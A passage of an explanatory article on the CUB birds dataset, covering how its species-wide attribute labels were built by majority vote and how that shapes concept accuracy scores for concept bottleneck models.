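# Species-wide attribute labels in the CUB birds dataset and what concept accuracy measures

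## What does the CUB birds dataset record, and what is concept accuracy?

Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) is a public collection of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. A group at Caltech and the University of California, San Diego released it in 2011 for research on fine-grained recognition, the task of telling apart categories that look very similar, such as two species of sparrow. Each photograph comes with the name of the species and a long list of the bird's visible properties, called attributes, such as "wing colour: black".

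Because of its attribute list, CUB has also been the standard visual test for concept bottleneck models since 2020. These models predict a bird's attributes from a photograph and then predict its species from those attributes, so a person can see which attributes a species prediction was based on. Papers on these models call the attributes concepts. They report the share of birds whose species the model predicts correctly, along with its concept accuracy, which is the share of attributes it predicts correctly. An attribute prediction counts as correct when it matches the attribute label, so concept accuracy depends on where the labels come from.

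### The photographs and their labels

In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, the technical report released with the dataset, Wah, Branson and colleagues describe how they built it. They took the species names from an online field guide, searched Flickr for photographs, and had several workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, check each result and filter out the bad ones. Most species ended up with about 60 photographs. Workers then drew a box around each bird, clicked on its body parts and answered questions about its appearance.

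The 28 questions came from a website that helps people identify birds. Each has a fixed set of options, and each option counts as one yes-or-no attribute, for a total of 312. Belly colour, for example, has 15 options. Most attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of one part of the bird. The clicks produced 15 keypoints per photograph, which record the positions of parts such as the beak or the tail and whether each part is visible.

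A worker answered 28 questions, and the 312 labels follow from the answers. *The Ignorant Led by the Blind* (Branson, Van Horn and colleagues, 2014) shows an example in which a worker asked about wing colour selects both black and white and marks the answer as "definitely" right. The other levels of certainty were "probably" and "guessing" (Wah, Branson and colleagues, *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop*, 2011). A worker could also choose "not visible" if the photograph did not show the part.

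The data files have one line for each attribute of each photograph, about 3.7 million lines in total. The README, copied on GitHub as *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, lists five fields: the image number, the attribute number, a 1 or a 0 for present or absent, a certainty code from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definitely), and the seconds the worker spent. A typical line might record image 2,051, wing colour black, present, certainty 4, six seconds.

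Accounts differ on how many workers provided each of those lines. In the technical report, Wah and colleagues mention attributes and part locations together, then describe releasing annotations from several workers per training image. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, which established how CUB is now used, write that a single worker provided each attribute annotation. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, likewise count one annotator per image. The README is consistent with the single-worker account but doesn't quite prove it. It lists a separate file of several workers' clicks for keypoints, but only one file for attributes, with no column identifying the worker.

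According to the conference paper, five workers marked the body parts in each CUB-200-2011 photograph, and one worker answered the attribute questions. The position of a keypoint is the median of the five workers' clicks, but the files hold no second answer to check an attribute label against. The claim that several workers answered the attribute questions may come from the smaller 2010 release, for which *Caltech-UCSD Birds 200* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) shows three answers for a single bird's forehead colour.

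### Errors in attributes and errors in species

That one person was usually not a birder. Koh and colleagues point out that some options are also nearly synonymous. For the same species, some workers chose a red belly and others a rufous (reddish-brown) one. Each option is a separate attribute, so one such disagreement changes two labels. Branson and colleagues, who include the makers of the dataset, add that people perceive colours differently, so one worker may call something blue when another would not. Picture quality also matters. In one of their examples, a poor photograph of a whip-poor-will led to many "guessing" answers.

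A photograph may not show every part of the bird, because a branch covers the legs, for example, or the bird faces away from the camera. Workers could answer "not visible" in these cases but did not always do so. Saralajew and colleagues reproduce a photograph that shows only the bird's head, yet the worker marked attributes of the body and tail. Attribute questions also seem to have been harder than clicking on parts. Wah and colleagues report that workers took an average of 7.6 seconds to answer an attribute question, with a wide spread, and 3.0 seconds to click on a part. Koh and colleagues responded to the noise in the labels by giving every photograph of a species the same attribute values, chosen by majority vote.

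The species names also have errors, which are a separate problem. *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists* (Van Horn, Branson and colleagues, 2015) reports that experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology checked the whole dataset and found 494 photographs under the wrong name. Of those, 252 show a species that is not among the dataset's 200, and 242 belong under one of the other 199 names. The paper gives an error rate of about 4.4%, though 494 out of 11,788 is closer to 4.2%.

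Wrong species names hardly matter for training. A classifier that Van Horn and colleagues trained on the expert-checked photographs did about as well as one trained on the original set. Wrong names in the test set matter more, because a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer. The same study found that the Mechanical Turk workers had discarded, on average, 11.6% of the correct photographs of a species, and that they were most likely to discard the difficult ones. CUB is therefore probably somewhat easier than an unfiltered set of bird photographs.

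These mistakes in species names don't affect the attribute labels on single photographs, because the worker was describing the bird in the picture, whatever its name. A wrong species name affects attributes only when someone assigns them by species.

### Models that predict attributes first

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The concept predictor $g$ turns an image $x$ into $k$ attribute scores, $\hat{c} = g(x)$. The class predictor $f$ turns those scores into a species, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. The scores are the bottleneck because $f$ receives no other information about the image.

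In their version of CUB, Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the 312 attributes, so $k$ is 112. The class predictor is a single linear layer. The concept predictor is Inception-v3, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Pretraining on ImageNet is common but carries a small risk. Caltech warns on the dataset's web page that CUB and ImageNet share some images, so a pretrained network may have already trained on some of the test photographs.

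Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts. In *independent* training, $g$ learns to predict the attribute labels from images, and $f$ learns to predict the species from the true attribute labels. The two meet only at test time, when $f$ has to work with predicted scores that are less tidy than anything in its training. *Sequential* training removes that mismatch: $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ produces. *Joint* training fits both parts at once, by minimising

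$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big],$$

where $L_Y$ measures the error on the species, $L_{C_j}$ measures the error on attribute $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attributes count. With a small $\lambda$ the training can bend the attribute scores towards whatever helps to name the species. For CUB, Koh and colleagues settled on $\lambda = 0.01$, the value with the best species accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high.

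Their joint model classified 80.1% of the test birds correctly, compared with 76.0% for the independent model and 75.7% for the sequential one. An ordinary network without attribute labels reached 82.5%. In a small experiment by Branson and colleagues, expert birders identified about 93% correctly, also from photographs alone, without the bird's song, behaviour or location.

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) proposed the concept embedding model (CEM), which learns two vectors for every attribute, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them in proportion to the attribute's predicted probability. The class predictor receives the mixed vectors instead of single scores, so it can get more information about each attribute.

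### Concept accuracy and its neighbours

Take $N$ test images and $k$ attributes. Let $\hat{c}_{ij}$ be the model's score between 0 and 1 for attribute $j$ in image $i$, and let $c_{ij}$ be the label, 1 for present and 0 for absent. Concept accuracy is the share of image-attribute pairs on which the score falls on the correct side of one half:

$$\text{concept accuracy} = \frac{1}{Nk} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{c}_{ij} \geq 0.5] = c_{ij}\,\big].$$

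The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Task accuracy is the share of images for which the model names the right species:

$$\text{task accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i].$$

Here is an invented case with three photographs and four attributes. Each cell holds the model's score, then the label.

| | Black wing | Yellow belly | Red crown | Striped back |
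|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0.9 / 1 | 0.2 / 0 | 0.1 / 0 | 0.3 / 0 |
| Photograph B | 0.6 / 0 | 0.4 / 1 | 0.1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |
| Photograph C | 0.8 / 1 | 0.1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 | 0.7 / 1 |

The model makes two mistakes, both on photograph B, where it marks a black wing that is not in the label and misses the yellow belly. Ten of the twelve pairs are right, so concept accuracy is 83%. If the model also gets the species wrong for B but right for the other two photographs, task accuracy is 67%.

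Now replace the model with a rule that marks every attribute absent. The rule is right on eight pairs out of twelve and has a concept accuracy of 67% without using the photographs at all. Two other measures guard against this. F1 ignores the correct absences. With $TP$ for attributes correctly marked present, $FP$ for those wrongly marked present and $FN$ for those missed,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

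The model in the table has three of the first kind and one of each of the others, so it scores 6/8, or 0.75, while the rule scores zero.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pair labelled "present" has a higher score than a randomly chosen pair labelled "absent". The table allows 4 × 8 = 32 such comparisons. The "absent" pair scores higher in only one of them (B's wing at 0.6 against its yellow belly at 0.4), so the AUC is 31/32, or 0.97. Uninformative scores give an AUC of 0.5.

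A rule that marks every attribute absent would score well on CUB, because any one bird has few of the attributes. Koh and colleagues put the average ratio of present to absent attributes at about 1 to 9, which would give the rule a score of 90%. Their results suggest a milder imbalance. They report an average attribute error of about 3% and an F1 of 0.92 for bottleneck models. If both figures are calculated over all pairs of bird and attribute, roughly one label in five must be positive. The rule would then score about 80%, which is still a high baseline.

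In a second comparison from the same paper, the gap between models is larger in F1 than in concept accuracy. Koh and colleagues tried to recover the attributes from an ordinary species classifier by fitting a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts them from the network's internal activations. Concept accuracy was about 97% for the bottleneck models and about 91% for the probe, while F1 was 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probe.

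Recent figures are similar. Saralajew and colleagues measured a concept accuracy of 94.8% for a joint CBM and 94.9% for a CEM, with AUCs of 0.89 and 0.90. They scored these models against the species-wide labels, as most papers since 2020 have done. The formula would work equally well with the labels that workers gave to single photographs, because it doesn't specify which labels to use for $c_{ij}$.

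### What the scores are for

Koh and colleagues wanted a model that people could question and correct. Their first example is a radiologist using a CBM to grade arthritis from a knee x-ray. She can check whether the model has scored a bone spur as present, and if she sees that the spur is an image artefact, she can overwrite the score and have $f$ recompute the grade. Birds are a similar case, since most people can tell the colour of a wing but few can name the species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues imagine a black bird with a black beak, for which switching only the size from medium to large may change the model's answer from crow to raven.

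Koh and colleagues simulated a user correcting a model's predicted attributes on CUB. They replaced the predictions with the species-wide labels, one group of attributes at a time (wing colour, for example), and counted an attribute as present only where the part was visible. Species accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had replaced several groups. They call these results optimistic because the simulated user never misjudges an attribute and all birds of a species share the same values.

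This kind of correction makes sense only if the model's score for "black wing" depends on the wing in the image. Koh and colleagues therefore say that the validity of corrections depends on how well the predicted attributes match the true ones, and they propose estimating this match by measuring concept accuracy on held-out images. They caution in a footnote that the held-out images may be skewed so that a model that has learned spurious correlations still reaches a high concept accuracy.

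## How are labels on single photographs turned into labels for a whole species?

In the version of CUB that most concept models use, every photograph of an American crow has the same attribute labels, regardless of how a worker labeled that particular photograph. Koh and colleagues made this version by taking a majority vote on each attribute across all the photographs of a species. The results are called class-level labels, because the species are the classes that the model has to tell apart. The workers' original answers are called per-image labels.

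### The vote and the filter

Written out as an algorithm, the procedure has three steps:

1. For each species and each of the 312 attributes, calculate the share of photographs on which the worker marked the attribute as present.
2. If the share is more than half, set the attribute to 1 for every photograph of the species. Otherwise set it to 0 for all of them.
3. Count the species in which each attribute now equals 1. Keep the attribute if there are at least 10, and drop it if there are fewer.

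In symbols, let $a_{ij}$ be the per-image label for attribute $j$ in photograph $i$, let $y_i$ be the species in that photograph, and let $n_s$ be the number of photographs of species $s$. Then

$$p_{sj} = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i:\,y_i = s} a_{ij}, \qquad m_{sj} = \mathbf{1}\big[p_{sj} > 0.5\big],$$

and attribute $j$ stays in the dataset if $\sum_s m_{sj} \geq 10$. The label used for training and scoring is $c_{ij} = m_{y_i j}$. Once the table $m$ exists, the label depends on the photograph only through the name of the species.

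The filter leaves 112 attributes. Koh and colleagues say only that the others were too sparse, but they explain why they used a similar filter on their knee x-rays. Rare findings had too few positive examples to learn from and made the final prediction worse. They dropped findings that were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays, a 5% cutoff that matches the bird filter's ten species out of 200.

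The filter counts species after the vote, so it can remove an attribute that is common in the photographs. If workers had marked an attribute on 40% of the photographs of every species, the vote would label it absent for every species and the filter would remove it.

PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, part of a software library for building concept models, lists the 112 remaining attributes. All 28 questions still have at least one option, though some have only one (black for eye colour, notched for tail shape, solid for belly pattern). Colours make up 82 of the attributes, with brown, grey, black, white, yellow and buff on various parts of the bird, plus blue on the forehead and crown.

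The filter removes every red, orange, green and rufous attribute, for all parts of the bird. That includes both attributes in the disagreement over whether a belly is red or rufous. CUB contains the cardinal and the scarlet tanager, but a model limited to the remaining 112 attributes has no score for whether either bird is red.

### A species whose males and females differ

In an invented example, the males of a species have a black crown and the females a brown one. The dataset has 60 photographs of the species, 36 of males and 24 of females, and the workers mostly answer correctly.

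| | Marked on males (of 36) | Marked on females (of 24) | Share of all 60 | Label for all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black crown | 34 | 1 | 58% | present |
| Brown crown | 1 | 22 | 38% | absent |

The vote improves the labels for the males. Two of them had lacked the "black crown" label, and now all 36 have it. The 24 females are now also labeled as having a black crown and not a brown one. On 22 of those photographs, the worker had correctly marked the crown as brown, so the vote replaced two right labels with two wrong ones on each. The final table holds only a 1 and a 0, so a user of the dataset can't tell this 58% majority from a unanimous one.

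When the sexes are evenly represented, the result can depend on small details of the count. Suppose there are 30 males and 30 females, and the crown is hidden in four photographs of each. Workers mark all 26 visible male crowns as black, 25 of the visible female crowns as brown, and the remaining female crown as black by mistake. Black then has 27 votes and brown has 25. As shares of all 60 photographs, these are 45% and 42%, so the species gets neither crown colour. As shares of the 52 photographs that show the crown, they are 52% and 48%, so the one mistake gives every bird of the species a black crown.

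Without that mistake, each colour would have exactly half of the 52 votes. The species would then get neither colour label if the rule requires more than half, and both if ties count as present.

Koh and colleagues don't say in the paper how they treated ties, or whether a "not visible" answer counted as a vote against the attribute. They say they used the visibility information to make the test-time corrections more realistic, but not in training.

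Koh and colleagues also say little about which photographs they counted in the vote on each species' labels. They describe the shared labels as an assumption about birds "in the training data", which suggests that they counted only training photographs. CUB has 5,994 training photographs and 5,794 test photographs. Koh and colleagues set aside a random fifth of the training photographs for validation, which leaves 4,796, the figure that *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also lists. If they counted only training photographs, each species' labels would be based on about 30 photographs on average, or 24 without the validation photographs. Workers' descriptions of the test photographs would then have had no influence on the labels used to score models on those photographs.

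### What voting fixes and what it does not

Voting was meant to reduce the noise described earlier. If the mistakes are independent, a vote removes nearly all of them. Suppose a species has 24 photographs, its members all look alike, and each worker has a 20% chance of getting a certain attribute wrong. The chance that at least half of the 24 workers are wrong is about one in a thousand.

Voting is less useful when workers use different words for the same thing. If half of them call a belly red and the other half call it rufous, neither option has a majority, and the species gets neither label even though every worker gave a reasonable answer.

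Uniform labels also make the species easier to predict. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this with artificial data. They gave each class a fixed list of attributes, then flipped individual values at random so that members of a class no longer matched exactly. Flipping more values increased the models' classification errors, both before and after a simulated user corrected the attributes. They regard majority voting as a way around this problem, and found that it reduced species errors on CUB.

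Koh and colleagues call the shared labels an approximation that is mostly true for CUB, and name occlusion and differences of sex and age as exceptions. They don't quantify "mostly". If a branch hides a crow's wing, the label "black wing" is still true of the bird, although nobody could confirm it from the photograph. But the label "black crown" is false of the brown-crowned female in the example, and labels for adult colours are false of a young bird that doesn't have them yet.

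### Class-level labels as the answers in test-time corrections

The simulated user who corrects a model's attributes takes the answers from the same species table. The user corrects attributes in groups, in random order. Each group contains all the remaining options of one question, so a single answer about wing colour sets six attributes. In the independent model, the class predictor takes zeros and ones, so it can use the answers directly. In the sequential and joint models, it takes raw scores that can be any number, so Koh and colleagues insert a typical low score for "absent" (the 5th percentile of that attribute's training scores) and a typical high score for "present" (the 95th percentile).

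If the model is given a photograph of one of the brown-crowned females and predicts a brown crown, the simulated user changes the crown to black to match the species table. This moves the prediction towards the right species, because the class predictor has learned to associate that species with a black crown. A real user would look at the photograph and confirm that the crown is brown, which could count against the right species.

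This is part of what Koh and colleagues mean when they call the results optimistic. Each simulated answer is in effect a clue from someone who already knows the species, and with enough answers the class predictor has the species' whole row of the table. Shin and colleagues found that correcting every attribute reduced the species error on CUB to 0%.

On SkinCon, a collection of skin-disease photographs that experts annotated image by image, the error was still about 29% after every correction. The labels are probably not the only cause of that gap. Shin and colleagues suspect that SkinCon's attributes leave out information needed for the diagnosis.

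A user can't report the colour of a wing that isn't in the picture, so Koh and colleagues set the corrected value of a hidden attribute to 0, whatever its class-level label.

However, 0 also means "absent". In class-level labels, "black wing" is 1 for every black tern, including those whose wings are out of view. If a correction sets it to 0 because the wing is hidden, a class predictor trained on those labels counts the 0 as evidence that the bird is not a black tern.

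Shin and colleagues tested corrections on CUB photographs for which the model had already predicted every attribute correctly, so the corrections should have changed nothing. With hidden attributes set to 0, the species error kept rising as they made more corrections, reaching more than seven times the error without corrections. They advise against setting hidden attributes to 0.

In the published correction results for CUB, answers taken from the species table therefore make corrections look more helpful than they would be with a real user, while zeros for hidden parts make them look less helpful. Koh and colleagues found a substantial improvement despite the zeros, but their results don't show how much of it would remain if the user answered from the photograph.

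### The knee x-rays in the same paper

The paper's other dataset has labels that vary within a class. It consists of 36,369 knee x-rays from 4,172 patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study of people who have arthritis of the knee or are at risk of it. The model first predicts ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then uses them to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. Radiologists assessed these findings on the x-rays, and two knees with the same grade can have different findings, so the grade alone does not determine them.

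Like the CUB attributes, most of the findings come from a single reader. Here, though, the reader was a radiologist, and Koh and colleagues did not take a vote.

Some x-ray labels for the healthiest patients also come from the grade rather than from a reading of the x-ray. The study assessed most of the findings only in patients who had reached grade 2 on the original five-level scale in at least one knee at some point. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and set those findings to zero.

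The x-rays are a more realistic test of corrections because the simulated radiologist gives the finding recorded for that particular knee. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the typical error in the grade (the root-mean-square error) from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

### How the practice spread

Tables that list attributes by class are older than concept bottleneck models. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling used one in 2009 for zero-shot recognition, the task of identifying kinds of animals that do not appear in the training photographs. Their system learned to predict attributes from photographs of some animals and could then identify a new kind by comparing its predictions with a list of that animal's attributes. Koh and colleagues count this work among the early bottleneck models.

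Zero-shot recognition needs attributes for each class because there are no training photographs of the new animal to annotate. The attribute table describes what the animal is generally like, and doesn't have to describe any particular photograph.

CUB has included such a table since 2011. Wah and colleagues describe it in the README as similar in format to the table in Animals with Attributes, a dataset used in zero-shot research. Its 200 rows are species, its 312 columns are attributes, and each entry is the percentage of the time that people think the attribute is present. In the example above, the entry for "black crown" would be 58. Koh and colleagues use a vote to turn percentages like this into zeros and ones, which they then use to label individual photographs.

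Other researchers soon adopted their version. Shin and colleagues list three 2022 papers that used majority voting: the one that introduced concept embedding models, one by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, and one by Sawada and Nakamura. Shin and colleagues also used it, but warned that it can be unfair to birds that differ from the majority of their species.

The 2025 abstract of *SUB*, a benchmark of synthetic bird images, calls training on class-level labels "common practice". Saralajew and colleagues describe Koh and colleagues' version as the version that evaluations of concept bottleneck models rely on. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* uses all 112 attributes and a reduced set of 22 that covers seven of the 28 questions. Its experiments on Animals with Attributes 2 also use class-level labels, with 85 attributes for each kind of animal.

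The loader in PyTorch Concepts makes the voted labels an easy choice because it downloads label files that Koh and colleagues have already processed, so researchers don't have to run the vote themselves. The files come from a folder called "class_attr_data_10", a name that probably refers to the 10-species threshold. They also contain the workers' certainty scores. Another version of the loader in PyTorch Concepts has an option to draw labels at random according to those scores, but by default it returns the voted labels unchanged.

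Anyone who shows these labels to people has to account for parts of the bird that are hidden in the photograph. For one experiment in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), the researchers picked six attributes that separate Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow, including a yellow nape and a striped breast. They kept only the standard test photographs in which all the relevant parts of the bird were clearly visible. Otherwise a participant might have seen a prediction about the breast of a sparrow photographed from behind, with no way to check it.

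## How often do the species-wide labels disagree with the photographs?

The species-wide label and the worker's answer for the photograph disagree on about 18% of CUB's image-attribute pairs, according to an audit by Saralajew and colleagues of the 112 attributes that most concept models use. They concluded that a model that really detected attributes in photographs would score only about 82% against the species-wide labels. The count is well supported, but the conclusion depends on how many of the disagreements are workers' mistakes.

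### The agreement rate

As before, $a_{ij}$ is the worker's answer on attribute $j$ in photograph $i$, and $m_{y_i j}$ is the class-level label for the species in that photograph. Let $\kappa_{ij}$ be the certainty score, from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definitely). Saralajew and colleagues pick a minimum certainty $t$, keep the set $K_t$ of image-attribute pairs with $\kappa_{ij} \geq t$, and calculate the share of those pairs on which the two labels match:

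$$\text{Agreement}(t) = \frac{1}{|K_t|} \sum_{(i,j) \in K_t} \mathbf{1}\big[a_{ij} = m_{y_i j}\big].$$

With $t = 1$, every pair counts and agreement is about 82%. With $t = 4$, only the "definitely" answers count. They make up about 55% of the pairs, and their agreement is about 84%. The other 45% therefore agree about 80% of the time, so the less certain answers match the species-wide labels almost as often as the certain ones.

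Bader, Girrbach and colleagues got nearly the same result when they built the *SUB* benchmark. They found 82.5% agreement over all the attributes and 79.4% over the smaller set that their benchmark also uses.

As long as the majority vote and the audit count the same photographs, 18% is the lowest disagreement possible with one value per species. If workers marked an attribute on a share $p$ of a species' photographs, the label "present" matches a share $p$ of them and the label "absent" matches $1 - p$. A majority vote always picks the label that matches more photographs.

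Most attributes are absent from most birds, so a form with every box left blank would match the class-level labels about 80% of the time, only slightly less often than the workers' answers do (82%). The results of Koh and colleagues implied that roughly one class-level label in five is "present". A model in *SUB* that almost never predicted an attribute as present scored 79.4% on CUB, which points to the same proportion.

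### Attributes that the species is supposed to have

The mismatch is easier to see among the "present" labels alone. For the 17 attributes that their benchmark shares with the usual 112, Bader and colleagues looked only at photographs of species with a class-level label of "present". Workers had marked the attribute in just 57.5% of those photographs.

Both 57.5% and 82% can be true at once. Take 1,000 image-attribute pairs, 200 of them with the class-level label "present", and suppose that the 57.5% holds for all attributes:

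| | Label "present" | Label "absent" | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Worker's answer matches | 115 | 705 | 820 |
| Agreement | 57.5% | 88% | 82% |

The 800 "absent" labels make up most of the total. Workers leave most of those boxes blank, as they would for almost any bird, so the total hides the poor match on the 200 attributes that describe what the species looks like.

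The vote also guarantees a minimum. It makes an attribute "present" only if workers marked it in more than half of the photographs, so the match on "present" labels should be above 50% whatever the birds look like. A result of 57.5% is not far above that. (If the vote ignored "not visible" answers, or used only the training photographs, the match could even fall below 50%.)

The 17 attributes seem to be worse than average. Saralajew and colleagues also report that in about 64 to 65% of the disagreements, the worker marked an attribute that the class-level label lacks. In the rest, the worker did not mark an attribute that the label includes. In the example, about 116 of the 180 disagreements would be of the first kind and 64 of the second. Workers would then have marked 136 of the 200 "present" attributes, or 68%.

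These estimates also give an F1 score for the workers. Treat their answers as if they were a model's predictions and score them against the class-level labels. There are 136 attributes correctly marked present, 116 wrongly marked present and 64 missed, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 136}{2 \times 136 + 116 + 64} \approx 0.60.$$

Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models reached 0.92 on this measure, matching the species table much more closely than people's descriptions of the photographs did.

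### Hidden parts, real differences and mistakes

Saralajew and colleagues give three reasons for the disagreements: parts that the photograph doesn't show, real differences between birds of the same species, and mistakes by the workers.

Agreement is lowest for attributes of the tail and wings and for fine details of shape, and higher for the bird's overall colour and size. Workers also marked the low-agreement groups as not visible most often. In one of the audit's example photographs, the class-level labels include a leg colour that nobody could see in the picture.

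However, hidden parts can't explain most of the disagreement. A worker who can't see the tail leaves the tail attributes unmarked, which causes a disagreement only where the class-level label is "present". About 35% of disagreements are in that direction. The "definitely" answers, which exclude everything marked as not visible, still disagree with the class-level labels 16% of the time.

Real differences between birds of one species usually cause disagreements in both directions. For the brown-crowned females in the earlier example, "black crown" is in the species table but not in the worker's answers, while "brown crown" is in the answers but not in the table. A worker who mistakes black for brown causes the same two disagreements, so the direction alone doesn't show whether the birds really differ or the worker made a mistake.

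A third pattern, split votes, probably explains why workers mark more attributes than the species table contains. If workers split evenly between grey, brown and buff for a wing, the species gets no wing colour, as with the red and rufous bellies. Each answer then counts as an attribute that the worker marked but the table lacks. Votes can split because the birds vary or because people use different words for the same colour.

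The best evidence on mistakes comes from a second round of labeling. For *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), Collins, Raman and colleagues asked 89 people recruited through the online platform Prolific to answer all 28 questions for two CUB test photographs each. Participants could divide their confidence between options, for example 70% grey and 30% brown. About half of the photographs were ones that concept models repeatedly got wrong, so they were probably harder than average.

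Collins and colleagues checked the answers by hand and found errors. Workers rarely chose buff, even when it was the right colour. They were also overconfident when they gave an option a high probability, and they often rounded up to 100%. Their answers about eye colour were consistent, but those about size and the colour of the upperparts varied more. Workers may therefore find size hard to judge, even though they can usually see it.

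If people are often sure of wrong answers, keeping only the "definitely" answers leaves many mistakes in place, which weakens one of the audit's arguments. Saralajew and colleagues take the small rise from 82% to 84% as a sign that the mismatch is structural and doesn't come from uncertain answers.

The second round of labeling doesn't show how common mistakes are, though. Collins and colleagues judged answers against the original CUB answers averaged over each species, and they stress that these averages are not definitive. A person who correctly describes an unusual bird would be counted as wrong. Measuring the workers' error rate would require several careful descriptions of the same photograph, and the original files have only one.

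The roughly 4% of photographs filed under the wrong species add a little more disagreement, because they get another species' attributes. If two species' labels were unrelated and a fifth of each were "present", they would differ on about 32% of attributes. Wrong names would then account for at most about 1.3 of the 18 percentage points of disagreement, and probably less, since people tend to confuse species that look alike.

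*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of fine-grained visual classification, introduced CUB++, a corrected version of the dataset. CUB++ uses the experts' corrected names and leaves out 119 training photographs and 133 test photographs of birds that belong to none of the 200 species. Most of the disagreement would remain, because the workers' attribute answers are unchanged and birds of one species still differ from each other.

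All these figures cover only the 112 attributes that the filter keeps. Collins and colleagues found that their participants gave substantial probability to attributes that the filter removes, so the usual labels also leave out things that people see in the photographs.

### Birds that look different from most of their species

The vote can give individual birds the wrong labels, and this can affect models trained on those labels. Shin and colleagues give the example of the black tern. Most of CUB's photographs of this species show black underparts, but a few show white ones. The difference is real, since black terns are white below outside the breeding season.

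After the vote, all of these birds are labeled as having black underparts. A model trained on these labels tends to predict black even for birds whose underparts are white in the photographs, and this helps it name the species correctly. If it predicted white, it could get the species wrong. The attribute and species predictions can therefore both count as correct even though the attribute prediction is wrong for the bird in the photograph.

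A user who corrects the model's attribute predictions faces the same problem. Shin and colleagues found that corrections reduced the species error for the unusual birds only when the user changed the attribute to the majority value.

Shin and colleagues treat this as a fairness question and imagine a model that predicts people's jobs from attributes that include race. If most physicians in the data are white and the labels follow the majority, the model might classify an Asian physician correctly only when it predicts that the person is white. They admit that the example is somewhat exaggerated. Their evidence from CUB covers a single species, so it shows how the harm can arise but not how many birds it affects.

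### Would an accurate detector score only 82%?

Saralajew and colleagues treat the agreement rate as a ceiling for a detector that judges every attribute from what the photograph shows. If the workers' answers describe what the photographs show, a detector that is always right would give the same answers and match the class-level labels on about 82% of pairs. A model could then score well above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species. The joint CBM and CEM that they tested scored about 95%.

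The assumption about the workers is weak. An accurate detector wouldn't repeat their mistakes, and the class-level labels don't contain all of them either, because the vote was meant to correct them. If a careless worker marks a crow's wing as brown, the detector's output and the class-level label can both be black. The audit counts a disagreement between the worker's label and the class-level label, but the detector would be scored as correct.

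The effect depends on how often workers are wrong. Let $q$ be the share of pairs on which the class-level label matches what the photograph shows, and suppose that workers give the wrong answer at random on a share $e$ of pairs. A worker's answer matches the class-level label if the label fits the photograph and the worker is right, or if the label doesn't fit and the worker is wrong. The observed agreement is therefore

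$$A = q(1 - e) + (1 - q)e = e + (1 - 2e)q.$$

With $e = 0.1$ and $A = 0.82$, this becomes $0.1 + 0.8q = 0.82$, so $q = 0.9$. An accurate detector would score 90%, not 82%. Other error rates give other ceilings:

| Assumed error rate of workers | Score of an accurate detector |
|---|---|
| 0% | 82% |
| 5% | 86% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 15% | 96% |
| 18% | 100% |

The 10% error rate is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real rate. The higher agreement among confident answers doesn't rule it out. If $q$ is 90% and workers are wrong on 10% of all answers but only 7.5% of "definitely" answers, agreement would be 82% across all answers and 84% among the "definitely" answers.

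The direction of the disagreements limits the force of this objection. In the 1,000-pair example, workers marked as present 116 of the 800 attributes that the species table lists as absent. An error rate above 14.5% would have produced more than 116 such marks from mistakes alone. At exactly 14.5%, an accurate detector would score about 95% against the class-level labels. So if errors are equally likely on every pair, those labels must be wrong for at least about 5% of pairs.

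Real mistakes are probably not so even. Workers may overlook an attribute more often than they mark one that isn't there, in which case the true agreement could be higher than 95%. It can't be 100%, because some photographs show white-bellied black terns and birds with hidden tails. The ceiling also depends partly on how a detector is supposed to treat hidden parts. A detector that reports only visible attributes loses a point for every hidden attribute that the species has, but one that is allowed to fill in the likely answer doesn't.

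In the audit, the CBM and CEM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the workers' answers for each photograph scored about 84% against the class-level labels, so 82% is not a strict limit for trained models. These models may also have used clues to the species, so their scores don't show what an accurate detector would get.

A weaker version of the audit's argument still holds. Suppose the 10% assumption is right, so the class-level labels match the photographs on 90% of pairs. A model with 95% concept accuracy can get at most 90 of its 95 points from those pairs. At least five must come from the 10% of pairs where the label and the photograph differ, so on at least half of those pairs the model predicted what is typical of the species rather than what the photograph shows.

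## Why can a model score well on attributes by recognising the species?

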